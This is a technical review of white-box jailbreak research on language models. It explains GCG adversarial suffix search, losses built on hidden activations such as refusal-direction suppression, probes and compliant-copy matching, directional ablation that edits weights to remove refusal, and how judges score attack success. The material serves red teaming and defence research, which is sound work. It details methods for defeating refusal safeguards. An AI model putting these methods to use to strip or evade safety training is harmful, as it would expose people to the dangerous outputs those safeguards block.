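# Adversarial attacks on language models that optimise hidden activations instead of output tokens

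## How attacks that optimise a prompt work

A language model continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train chat models further to refuse certain requests, such as requests for malware. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, often as role-play or invented scenarios. Since 2023 researchers have had a reliable automatic alternative. A program tries small changes to a prompt and computes the attack loss for each, a number that represents how far the model still is from complying. It then keeps the change with the lowest loss and repeats the process.

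Most of these programs compute the attack loss from the model's output, the probabilities of possible next tokens. A smaller group computes it from hidden activations, the vectors inside the network that are used to compute those probabilities. Some defences, such as circuit breakers, also work on activations, which is one reason to ask whether the choice of loss matters. Apart from the loss, the two kinds of attack work in nearly the same way.

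### White-box access and who uses it

The searches need white-box access, which means having the model's weights and so being able to read every activation and compute gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if each number in the input changed slightly. Users of a commercial chatbot can only send and receive text, but developers have white-box access to their own models, as does anyone who downloads a model with public weights.

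The most obvious legitimate use is red teaming, in which developers attack their own system to find and fix faults before release. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) argues that red teaming by hand cannot cover the range of situations a model will encounter. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), a software framework for prompt search, adds benchmarking defences, auditing what a model has memorised, and studying model internals. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) reports an unusual use, in which attacks on models that had supposedly forgotten certain facts after further training recovered significantly more of that information than direct questions did.

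Malicious users of open models have the same access, but they also have options besides prompts, such as fine-tuning the model to stop refusing.

### The suffix and the target-token loss

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, set the pattern that most later work follows. The attack program leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends an adversarial suffix, a short run of tokens that it can change. The suffix usually reads as gibberish. It is followed by a few fixed tokens from the chat template, the formatting that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and then by the model's reply. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, put the number of possible twenty-token suffixes above 10^100 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

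What the attacker wants is a reply that a judge would count as a jailbreak. That is a yes-or-no verdict on a finished text, and a gradient search needs something smoother. Zou and colleagues therefore chose an opening phrase, "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, and searched for suffixes that make this opening likely. If the opening consists of tokens t₁ to t_H and x is the whole prompt, the target-token loss is

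L(x) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x) = −( log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(t_H | x, t₁, …, t_H₋₁) ).

For example, if the tokens in a three-token opening have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, their product is 0.405 and the loss is about 0.9. If the first token instead has a probability of only 0.001, because the model is about to refuse, the loss is about 7.1. Most of the optimisation goes into making the model produce the first token or two of the opening.

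Zou and colleagues considered other targets. A complete harmful answer would tie the search to one request and to one of many acceptable wordings. A single "Sure" is too loose, because a suffix could produce it by changing the subject to a joke. The affirmative phrase is a compromise, and it assumes that a model that starts to comply will continue. Models don't always do so. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found enough replies that agreed and then refused that they put them in a separate category.

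### One step of Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The search method that Zou and colleagues introduced is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. Each iteration has four stages.

1. The program represents every suffix token as a list of zeros with a single one at that token's place in the vocabulary, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to that list. The result is an estimate, for each position and each token in the vocabulary, of how much a swap would change the loss.
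2. For each position it keeps a shortlist of the tokens with the most promising estimates.
3. It draws a random batch of candidates from the shortlists. Each candidate is the current suffix with one token replaced. The program runs the model on every candidate and computes the exact loss.
4. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix.

The third stage has to test the candidate swaps because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing one token with another is a large change. The gradient estimates are accurate enough to narrow the options from far too many to test down to a manageable number, but not to identify the best one.

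Mazeika and colleagues found that GCG took about 20 minutes to optimise one prompt against a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. They wanted to use GCG during training to teach a model to refuse the prompts the search was currently producing against it, but GCG was too slow to start each search afresh. Instead, they kept a pool of suffixes and improved them a little each round. GCG then succeeded against their model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The training gave weaker protection against attacks very different from GCG.

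A variant adds up the losses over several requests and several models to find one suffix that works for all of them. Zou and colleagues found that such suffixes transferred to systems whose weights they had never seen. Their success rates were 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2, all models from 2023, counting an attack as successful if at least one of a handful of suffixes worked. Transfer is the main reason white-box searches concern people who keep their weights private.

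### Loss, search method and search space

An attack that optimises a prompt combines three choices, which papers often group under one name. The loss is the number to lower, the search method is the procedure for lowering it, and the search space is the set of things the procedure may try, either real tokens or arbitrary input vectors. Ben-Tov and Sharif's framework lets a user replace the loss or the search method without changing anything else. The loss can use output probabilities, activations or attention scores. The search method can use gradients as GCG does, work on a continuous version of the problem and convert the result to tokens, or query the loss without using gradients.

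The search method alone can determine whether an attack succeeds. Zou and colleagues compared GCG, which tests replacements at all suffix positions, with AutoPrompt, an older method that picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. Both used the same loss, number of steps and candidates per step. The task was to make Llama 2 7B Chat output an exact harmful string, so no judge was needed to decide whether an attack had succeeded. GCG succeeded 57% of the time and AutoPrompt 3%. Two continuous methods, PEZ and GBDA, scored zero. So when a paper introduces a new loss together with a new search and reports a higher success rate, readers cannot tell from that rate alone whether the loss caused the improvement.

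The search space matters just as much. Before a model processes a token, it looks up the token's embedding, a vector of numbers. An embedding-space attack skips the tokens and adjusts these vectors directly. Schwinn and colleagues did this with the target-token loss, using gradient descent to move all the vectors at once. On Llama 2, their attack worked for 68.5% of requests when they counted only the first time the target opening appeared, and for 100% when any attempt during the search could count. The vectors it finds usually don't correspond to any text, so nobody can type them into a chat window. A model's weakness in embedding space is therefore a warning about what its weights permit, but it doesn't prove that a working prompt exists.

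*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) presents two methods that change different parts of GCG. Activation-Guided GCG replaces only the loss. Soft-GCG keeps a loss on the target tokens but changes the search method and the search space. It runs gradient descent over weighted mixtures of tokens and gradually sharpens each mixture until it is a single real token. Soft-GCG took 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for GCG.

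| Attack | Loss | Search method | Search space |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Target-token | Gradient shortlist, then exact trials at all positions | Tokens |
| AutoPrompt, as Zou and colleagues ran it | Target-token | Gradient shortlist, then exact trials at one position | Tokens |
| Embedding-space attack | Target-token | Gradient descent | Input vectors |
| Soft-GCG | Computed on target tokens | Gradient descent | Mixtures of tokens, converted to tokens |
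| Activation-Guided GCG | Activation | As in GCG | Tokens |

### The residual stream and the refusal direction

An activation loss needs something to measure inside the model. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each token position the model carries a vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds to it:

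new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

Attention brings in information from earlier positions and is the only way one token can affect another. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Each activation is identified by a layer and a token position, so a loss on activations has to specify both. The chat-template tokens after the user's text are especially interesting because any information the model has computed about the request must pass through them before the reply starts.

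Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in those positions. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream, and for each layer and template position subtracted the average harmless vector from the average harmful one:

r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless).

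This yields one candidate vector for each pair of layer and position. The researchers tested each candidate on separate instructions. A good candidate makes the model stop refusing when removed, makes it refuse harmless requests when added, and otherwise changes its behaviour little. The best candidate is the refusal direction. These tests link the vector to refusal, whereas the averages alone would only show that the model represents harmful and harmless requests differently, which could be due to topic or tone.

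Removing it is directional ablation. Let u be the refusal direction scaled to length one. For an activation x, the product u·x measures how far x extends along u, and ablation subtracts exactly that part:

x′ = x − (u·x) u.

In two dimensions, if u points along the horizontal axis, ablation turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues do this at every layer and every position while the model runs, so that no later computation can use the direction. They also achieve the same effect permanently by editing each matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it can no longer write along u. The intervention sharply reduced refusals across 13 open chat models.

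Directional ablation and activation losses are easy to confuse because both involve the refusal direction. Ablation overwrites the model's activations as it runs. With an activation loss, the program reads the activations during the search, for instance to measure how strongly the refusal direction is present, and uses that number to choose between suffixes. The search produces a string of text that is then given to an unmodified model, so any change in the activations comes from the prompt. Ablation can set u·x to zero directly, whereas a suffix search must find tokens that lower it, and there may be none.

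### Attack success rate and its judges

Papers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack works. They use a judge to determine which attempts count as successes. Three kinds of judge are in use, and their verdicts differ so much that an ASR means little unless the reader knows which judge was used.

Refusal-phrase matching takes the least compute of the methods for judging whether an attack succeeded. It counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it does not distinguish harmful answers from nonsense.

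Safety classifiers are models that label a reply as safe or unsafe. Arditi and colleagues used one, Llama Guard, alongside phrase matching for this reason. The HarmBench classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues trained for the purpose, checks whether the model exhibited the specific behaviour or clearly tried to. Buggy malicious code still counts, since the aim is to test the model's safeguards, not its programming ability.

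A harmfulness grader asks how useful the reply would be to the person asking. In Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, a language model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Turning this score into an ASR takes a cut-off, and researchers choose different ones.

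Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated success by 0.48 on average, the HarmBench classifier by 0.013 and their own grader by 0.012. Phrase matching's ranking of the attacks was also negatively correlated with the human ranking (−0.39, against 0.82 for HarmBench and 0.85 for the grader). This is a more serious flaw than the overstatement, because attacks could still be compared if the judge overstated them all equally.

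In Cakar and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2 7B, the measured success of activation-guided suffixes depended heavily on the scoring method. The suffix that scored highest by phrase matching reached 91%, but it scored only 9% on Llama Guard and 1% on the HarmBench classifier. Harmful requests with no suffix scored 39% by phrase matching and zero on both classifiers. Directional ablation's scores dropped far less, from 98% by phrase matching to 54% on Llama Guard and 62% on the HarmBench classifier.

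Stricter judges can also disagree with one another. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that GCG's success rate on Llama 2 was 34% by phrase matching, 4% by a trained classifier and 18% by a grader that follows the StrongREJECT instructions. For an attack that wraps requests in nested fiction, the classifier found no successes on any of three models, while the grader found a 37% success rate. The study covers 50 requests, and nobody has checked its grader against human labels in this setting, so it shows that the judges disagree but not which one is right.

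The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the maximum reply length and the number of attempts. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum reply length can shift a phrase-matching ASR by up to 30%. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is about 60% for p = 1% and K = 90. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of their requests 100 times, unchanged and with no attack, and counted a request as broken if any reply was judged a success. By this measure, phrase matching counted 100% of requests as broken, the grader 50%, and an informal reading by hand about 42%. They recommend trying each request without the attack as many times as with it.

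## Attack losses defined on hidden activations

To build an activation loss, a researcher chooses which activations to read and what values they should have. Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, give a general formula for this in a method they call subspace rerouting:

L = α₁ d(h₁, E₁) + … + α_K d(h_K, E_K).

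Here h₁ to h_K are the activations that the program reads, and E₁ to E_K are their target regions. The distance d is zero when an activation is inside its region, and the weights α set how much each activation counts. A search such as GCG lowers L just as it would a target-token loss.

Published activation losses differ mostly in which activations they target. Some target any activation with no component along the refusal direction, which is a very large region because the rest of the activation is unconstrained. Others target a single point, such as the activation of a model that complies. The choice of target determines which suffixes score well.

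### Suppressing the refusal direction

Let h be the activation at one layer and token position and, as before, let u be the refusal direction scaled to length one. Three losses use the product u·h, called the projection:

signed: L = u·h

squared: L = (u·h)²

cosine: L = (u·h) / ‖h‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. Suppose that u = (1, 0) and that a harmful request produces h = (3, 4). The projection is 3 and the squared loss is 9. Since h has length 5, the cosine is 0.6. The table adds four other points to which a suffix might move the activation. Its last column is for the matching losses described further on.

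| Activation | Signed | Squared | Cosine | Squared distance from (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3 | 9 | 0.6 | 9 |
| (3, 40) | 3 | 9 | 0.07 | 1,305 |
| (−3, 4) | −3 | 9 | −0.6 | 9 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The squared loss is lowest when the projection is zero, the value that directional ablation sets directly. The loss penalises a projection of −3 as heavily as one of 3. Its gradient is proportional to the projection, so it guides the search less as the projection approaches zero.

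The signed loss has no minimum, so the search can always lower it by making the projection more negative, and the gradient stays the same size throughout. Whether that helps depends on how negative projections affect the model's behaviour. The refusal direction comes from the difference between two averages, which doesn't guarantee that harmless prompts have a projection of exactly zero, or that pushing the projection far below theirs makes the model more compliant.

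Cakar and colleagues tried both forms on Llama 2 7B. Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, use a signed loss with an extra step. They record the activation of the last input token for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and keep only the top two. This reduces each activation h to a pair of numbers, g(h). Let e be the unit vector that points from the centre of the harmful prompts to the centre of the harmless ones in this plane, which they call the acceptance direction. Written as a quantity to minimise, their loss is

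L = −e·(g(h) − g(h₀)),

where h₀ is the activation of the starting prompt. Since h₀ doesn't change during the search, this amounts to a signed projection onto a direction in the plane.

The reduction makes sense only if the prompts differ mainly in harmfulness. On Llama 2 7B, the two axes captured 50% of the total variance, and 86% of that was variance between the two groups. On Gemma 7B, differences between the groups accounted for only 8% of the variance in the full activation space, so the acceptance direction is much less meaningful for that model.

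The loss used by Lin and colleagues also has no lowest value. If the search continues too long, the suffix can change the prompt's meaning so much that the model answers an unrelated question. The loss alone doesn't distinguish a prompt that the model has stopped refusing from one that is no longer about anything harmful, so they stop the search as soon as a judge accepts the reply.

#### Cosine losses and target values

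The cosine loss divides by the length of the activation, so a search can lower it without changing the refusal component. In the example, (3, 40) has the same projection as (3, 4), but its cosine is about 0.07 instead of 0.6. At (3, 4), the direction of steepest descent is proportional to (−4, 3), so a step in that direction adds three units to the other component for every four it removes along u.

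This isn't necessarily a defect, because models such as Llama rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention block and MLP. A refusal component of 3 therefore has much less influence in a vector of length 40 than in one of length 5. The cosine measures the component relative to the vector's length, while the squared and signed losses measure only its absolute amount.

Instead of pushing the projection to zero or towards minus infinity, a loss can aim for a chosen value. Winninger and colleagues do this in one version of subspace rerouting. They begin with the projection for the original request, u·h₀, and set a coefficient a for each layer:

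L = Σ α ((1 + a)(u·h₀) − u·h)².

The sum runs over the chosen layers. With a = −1, the target is zero and each term is the ordinary squared loss. With a = −2, the target is the negative of the starting value, so a request that starts at (3, 4) has a loss of 36 at the start and zero at (−3, 4). The loss then allows a negative projection but penalises going beyond the target.

Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, quotes a different formula from the code that accompanies subspace rerouting. There the target is a cosine:

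L = Σ (−α − cos(h, u))²,

where α is now the size of the negative cosine that the attack aims for at each layer. The two formulas treat (3, 4) and (3, 40) differently, so results from the code don't necessarily say anything about the loss in the paper.

#### Crossing a classifier's boundary

Winninger and colleagues' most successful version uses linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate from one activation whether a prompt is harmful. A probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), where w and b are learned and σ converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1. On their prompts, probes were more than 95% accurate by the third layer. If p is the probability that the prompt is harmful, the loss is

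L = −Σ α log(1 − p).

(The paper describes p as the probability of the harmless class, but with that definition the search would make prompts look more harmful.)

When w equals u and b is zero, the term for each layer simplifies to log(1 + e^(u·h)), which is about 3.05 at (3, 4) and 0.05 at (−3, 4). The probe loss behaves much like the signed loss on the harmful side, but it levels off once the activation is well inside the harmless region. Moving the activation further in that direction lowers the loss only slightly and never raises it.

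Winninger and colleagues found that their trained probes had w close to the refusal direction and b close to zero, and concluded that probes and refusal directions define nearly the same regions. The probe loss was still more successful than the direction-based loss on three of their four models, and they suspected that they had chosen a poor direction-based loss. One possible reason for the gap is that their direction-based loss penalises overshooting and the probe loss does not.

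The probes' training prompts were mostly about hacking, and few covered subjects such as explosives. Many of the resulting suffixes led the model to start on the topic of bombs but then write a Python class named "Bomb". These suffixes got the desired classification by changing the subject to something innocuous.

### Layers and positions

A model with 32 layers and a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 residual-stream vectors before it generates any output. Cakar and colleagues compared four ways to choose among them. In the table, h(ℓ, p) is the activation at layer ℓ and position p, and ℓ* is the layer the refusal direction comes from. The last column gives a small example with two layers and two positions. The projections at the first and last positions are 1 and 3 at ℓ*, and 0 and 2 at the other layer. When only one position is chosen, it is the last.

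| Scope | Loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one position | (u·h(ℓ*, p))² | 9 |
| One layer, all positions | Mean over p of (u·h(ℓ*, p))² | (1 + 9) / 2 = 5 |
| One position, all layers | Mean over ℓ of (u·h(ℓ, p))² | (9 + 4) / 2 = 6.5 |
| All layers, all positions | Mean over ℓ and p of (u·h(ℓ, p))² | (1 + 9 + 0 + 4) / 4 = 3.5 |

Cakar and colleagues tested the signed loss only at a single layer and position. Each scope corresponds to a guess about where refusal happens. If it happens at one spot, the narrowest loss should be enough, and if it is spread through the network, the broadest should work better. But better results from the broadest loss wouldn't prove that refusal is spread out, because, as they acknowledge, a loss with more terms may simply give the search a richer gradient.

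Averaging also has side effects. In these models a token cannot affect earlier positions, so a suffix cannot change the activations of the request before it. When the loss covers all positions, those activations add a constant that raises the reported loss but does not affect which suffix is chosen. Winninger and colleagues exclude this constant by using only positions from the start of the changed text onwards. Activations also usually have larger norms in deeper layers, so an average of squared projections tends to depend most on the later layers.

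Cakar and colleagues used a single direction for every layer, which Arditi and colleagues had computed from layer 14 at the last position. Winninger and colleagues computed a separate direction for each layer and compared them. In all four of their models, the directions in later layers were nearly parallel, with cosines approaching 1, while those in early layers differed more. If the pattern holds in Llama 2 7B, which is much larger than their models, reusing one direction is reasonable in later layers but questionable in early ones. A loss that covers all layers would then include early-layer terms that have little to do with refusal.

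Winninger and colleagues ran the most direct test of how many layers a loss needs, using the probe loss and a suffix of only three tokens on Llama 3.2 1B, a model with 16 layers. When the loss covered one middle layer, the search got the probe at that layer to classify the prompts as harmless, but the activations returned to the harmful side within a few layers and every attempt failed. A loss on one middle and one late layer succeeded in 54% of attempts, and a loss on three layers spread through the model succeeded in all of them.

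An activation loss can reach its minimum while the model still refuses, because later layers recompute what the suffix had suppressed. But optimising over more layers doesn't always help. On Llama 2 7B, Cakar and colleagues' squared loss did no better over all layers at one position than at a single layer. Their experiment differs from Winninger and colleagues' in the model, the loss and how the direction is obtained. Winninger and colleagues also say that they didn't have time to compare enough combinations of layers to draw a general conclusion.

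Early layers have a practical advantage, because an activation loss requires running the model only up to the deepest layer it uses. Some of Winninger and colleagues' attacks used just a third of the model. A target-token loss requires running the whole model for every candidate, because the probabilities come out at the end.

The loss can also be defined on individual attention heads, the units within an attention block that each draw information from selected earlier tokens. Winninger and colleagues identified the three or four heads per model that contributed most to refusal and tried two losses on them. The first falls as the heads attend more to the suffix and less to the harmful words. The second is the sum of the lengths of the heads' output vectors, so it is lowest when the heads add nothing to the residual stream. The second worked slightly better, but on most models both were much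 less effective than losses on the residual stream. Finding the right heads also requires a separate analysis of each model.

### Matching the activations of a compliant copy

Direction suppression leaves almost the entire activation unconstrained. In the two-dimensional example only half of it is free, but a real residual stream has thousands of dimensions and the loss constrains one. Activation matching constrains all of them by specifying a reference vector h_ref:

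L = ‖h − h_ref‖².

If the reference is (0, 4), which ablation produces from (3, 4), then the point (0, 1) has a squared-projection loss of zero because it has no refusal component, but its matching loss is 9. The original activation (3, 4) has the same matching loss, even though it keeps its full refusal component. Matching therefore favours prompts that leave the rest of the activation as it is in the reference. If the reference is good, this rules out prompts that remove the refusal component but disrupt the model's other computations. If the reference differs from the attacked model in ways unrelated to refusal, some of the optimisation goes towards reproducing those differences.

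*FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) takes its reference activations from a copy of the attacked model that complies. The copy is fine-tuned on 2,500 harmful replies with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. For the activation version of the attack, fine-tuning changes only the layers up to the fourth, so all later layers are identical in the two models. The loss compares activations at layer 20, which then feed into the same remaining layers in both models. If fine-tuning had changed layers throughout the copy, similar activations at layer 20 might lead to different behaviour.

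The copy first receives the harmful request alone and writes the beginning of a reply, with tokens t₁ to t_K. The program then runs both models over these same tokens. The attacked model reads the request together with the adversarial text before the reply, while the copy reads only the request. The loss is the average squared distance between their residual streams:

L_D = (1/K) Σ ‖h_attacked(request + adversarial text, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) − h_copy(request, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)‖²,

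where the sum runs over i from 1 to K. Most of the losses described so far read the activations of the prompt and stop before the first word of the reply. This one follows the model into the reply, so a prompt scores well only if the attacked model remains close to the compliant copy over several tokens of harmful text.

Even a perfect match at these positions would not quite guarantee identical output, because the later layers also use the activations at the prompt's positions, which differ between the two models and which the loss does not compare.

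Thompson and Sklar combine this with ordinary target-token forcing on the first F tokens of the copy's reply:

L_F = −(1/F) (log p(t₁ | prompt) + … + log p(t_F | prompt, t₁, …, t_F₋₁)).

The printed version omits the minus sign, but it has to be there because the search minimises the total. The full loss is L_F plus L_D, with L_D now covering the tokens after the first F, plus terms that favour fluent text. Each token's contribution to the forcing loss also has a floor. Once a token is likely enough, making it likelier no longer reduces the loss, so the search turns to the rest of the loss.

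The FLRT paper gives several reasons for using a copy of the attacked model. The search is pushed less towards an exact wording, and a reply from a close relative of the attacked model is more likely to be one that the attacked model could produce. Distillation, which trains or steers one model towards another's behaviour, is also expected to use data more efficiently. These reasons apply equally to a second version of FLRT, which matches the copy's output probabilities at each token instead of its activations. A result for FLRT therefore supports activation losses only if the experiment used the version that matches activations.

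The method requires a compliant copy of the model, and anyone who has built one already has a model that answers harmful requests. For that person, the attack is useful mainly for testing the original model or finding prompts that might work on other models. Thompson and Sklar point out that developers often already have a suitable model, a "helpful only" version from before safety training. They could use it and skip the fine-tuning, but its later layers would usually differ from those of the released model, and distances between activations would be harder to interpret.

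### Matching without a second model

The reference can also come from the attacked model itself. Akar's method, ActGCG, uses activation steering, which adds a multiple of some vector v to the residual stream while the model runs. Akar builds v from harmful and harmless prompts and adds a negative multiple to steer the model away from refusal. The program records the steered activations at the chat-template tokens between the user's text and the reply, then turns steering off and searches for a suffix that reproduces them:

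L = Σ ‖h(ℓ, p) − h_steered(ℓ, p)‖²,

with the sum running over those positions and four layers in the middle and later parts of the model.

ActGCG makes clear how close the two families of loss are. Suppose the steering removes the refusal component from h₀ completely. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the resulting vector splits into two parts:

‖h − h_ref‖² = (u·h)² + (squared change in everything perpendicular to u).

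At (0, 1) in the example, the first part is 0 and the second is 9. Matching an ablated activation is therefore the same as squared suppression with a penalty for changing the rest of the activation. Winninger and colleagues included such a penalty, separately weighted, in their direction-based loss and found that it contributed very little. At least on their small models, successful suffixes didn't depend on keeping the rest of the activation unchanged.

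There may be no suffix that produces the steered activations. Akar tested ActGCG on two behaviours, answering in German and not refusing. Suffixes reproduced the German vector's effect almost perfectly, but reproduced the anti-refusal vector's effect only in part when a strict judge scored the replies. Akar also ran the search in embedding space to help tell whether a poor match was due to a poor search or an unreachable target. The match found in embedding space serves as an upper bound on what any suffix of tokens could achieve. Winninger and colleagues similarly suggest treating a stuck search as a hint that ordinary inputs don't produce the steered behaviour.

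A third kind of reference is the average harmless prompt. Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, record the activations of 128 harmless prompts at one layer, compute their mean μ, and use the distance

L = ‖h − μ‖.

The attack replaces words in the harmful request, without adding a suffix or using gradients. A language model proposes substitutes for each word, and the program keeps a substitute if it brings the activation closer to μ and a language model confirms that the request still has the same intent. The search stops when the attacked model gives a reply that a judge accepts as a jailbreak.

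The intent check is essential because, without it, the most effective way to approach the harmless average μ would be to ask for something harmless. The distance is not expected to reach zero, since individual harmless prompts are themselves some way from μ. It is informative only for comparing candidates. Even then, because the distance reflects subject, style and length as well as harmfulness, it may fall through a change in topic or phrasing that has no bearing on refusal.

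### Adding a refusal term to a target-token loss

The two kinds of loss can also go into one sum. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, add a squared refusal term to the loss that GCG normally uses. If y is the target reply and x the whole prompt, their loss, called IRIS, is

L = −(1 − β) log p(y | x) + β Σ (r·h)²,

where r is the refusal direction and the sum runs over the residual-stream activations of the last input token at every layer. Apart from the averaging, the second term is the same as Cakar and colleagues' loss for one position and all layers. Setting β to 0 gives back the target-token loss, and setting it to 1 leaves only the refusal term.

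The two terms can have very unequal influence even when β is 0.5. Take a prompt with a target-token loss of 7.1, as in the earlier example of a model about to refuse. If r has length one and the projection is 3 at each of 32 layers, the refusal term is 32 × 3² = 288, about forty times as large. The balance depends on the scale of the model's activations, so a good β for one model may be a poor one for another. FLRT has a similar problem because it adds a log-probability to a squared distance without a weight to balance them. Huang and colleagues tried five values of β, including 0 and 1, and found that the choice had a moderate effect and that a mixture of the two terms worked best.

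The combined loss favours prompts that both lower the refusal component and make a particular reply likely. The refusal term alone doesn't constrain what the model writes, so it can be low even for a prompt that has drifted off the subject. Adding a target reply about the requested topic penalises that drift. The refusal term is still needed because the target-token term doesn't measure whether the model remains likely to refuse later on.

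Huang and colleagues also changed the target text. They replaced "Sure, here is" with the model's reply to the request under directional ablation, which is close to what the model would write if it didn't refuse. This gave somewhat stronger suffixes than the standard phrase. The complete method therefore differs from GCG in both its target text and its refusal term, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of reading activations.

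Another version of the loss measured refusal with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to re-express activations as a large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Individual units are often easier to interpret than raw activations. The loss penalised units that were active on harmful requests and favoured those active on harmless ones. It was consistently weaker than the version that used a single direction.

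### What each loss needs in advance

Unlike a target-token loss, which needs little more than a target phrase, every activation loss requires some preparation on the specific model under attack. Errors in this preparation carry over to the search.

| Loss | Prompts or training data | Extra models | Choices to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction suppression | Harmful and harmless prompts | None | Source of the direction, form, layers and positions |
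| Probe | Labelled harmful and harmless prompts | A trained probe for each layer | Layers |
| Compliant copy | Harmful requests with compliant replies | A fine-tuned copy of each attacked model | Layer, number of forced tokens |
| Steered activations | Harmful and harmless prompts | None | Steering strength, layers, positions |
| Harmless average | Harmless prompts | Models to suggest words and check intent | Layer |
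| IRIS | Harmful and harmless prompts | None | Source of the direction, β, target reply |

The contrast prompts should differ in harmfulness and in as little else as possible. Otherwise the difference between their average activations also reflects topic, length or format, and the search will lower the loss by changing those. Winninger and colleagues use pairs in which the harmless prompt is a light rewrite of the harmful one, such as a request to secure a database instead of breaking into it. Huang and colleagues also use matched pairs for this purpose.

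Winninger and colleagues describe a method that computes a refusal direction without prompts, by subtracting the output vectors of words typical of compliance, such as "Sure", from those of words typical of refusals, such as "I". It suits models like Llama 3.2, which nearly always start a refusal with the same word, better than Gemma 2, whose refusals vary more. A loss based on this direction is technically an activation loss, but it measures something very close to the probability of an opening word, at an earlier layer.

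The layer is the hardest setting to choose on principle. Mura and colleagues select it by trial for each model. Huang and colleagues shortlist two refusal directions by how well ablation works with each, then keep the one that produces better suffixes. Choosing settings by attack success makes sense when the aim is to find a model's weaknesses, but it complicates comparisons with target-token losses. If several settings are tried for the activation loss, a fair test would try the same number of target phrases.

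## Why a loss on output tokens can mislead an attack

Activation losses take more preparation than a target-token loss, but the theoretical case for them starts from two weaknesses of the latter. A suffix can have a low target-token loss and still fail to jailbreak the model, and a defence can alter the model so that lowering this loss leads the search away from suffixes that work.

### The target phrase as a proxy

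In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call an attack loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, an attack can fail even when the search finds the best possible value, and more computation or another search method won't fix the loss. An attack with a consistent loss can also fail because the loss is hard to optimise, but in that case more computation or another search method may help.

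The target-token loss is an inconsistent measure of an attack's success because a model can produce the target phrase and then refuse. Thompson and Sklar saw this on Llama 2 even with a loss close to zero. They traced some of the failures to prompts that contained part of the target phrase. The model repeats what it has just read, the loss drops, and the search has little left to improve even though the model then refuses. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, give a similar example from Gemma 1.1 7B, where GCG found a suffix that gave the target opening a probability above 60%, but the model completed the reply harmlessly.

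The target phrase can also be needlessly improbable. Thompson and Sklar asked Llama 3 8B for bomb-making instructions without using an attack. The probability that its reply would begin with "Here" was 4 × 10⁻⁶, and the probability for "Sure" was 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. These correspond to losses of about 12.4 and 32.5 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Either word would suit the attacker, but a search for "Sure" starts with a loss 20 nats higher, because "Sure" is 500 million times less likely. "Here" is probably a much easier target, although the starting probabilities don't measure how hard each search is, since one token swap might make both words much more likely.

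Another problem is that the loss adds up all the tokens in the phrase, although the first one or two matter most. Suppose the phrase has ten tokens. With suffix A, each has a probability of 0.5 given the ones before it. With suffix B, the first has a probability of 0.001 and the other nine are certain. Both suffixes have a loss of about 6.9, but the model starts with the affirmative word half the time under suffix A and once in a thousand replies under suffix B. *Don't Say No* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem token shift and gives the early tokens more weight to correct it.

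Zhou and colleagues also checked how well the loss predicts success. They ran GCG for 500 steps and measured the success rates of 50 suffixes at every 25th step. The suffix with the lowest loss was not the most successful, either over the whole run or among the last 50. Phrase matching and the HarmBench classifier both gave this result for the last 50.

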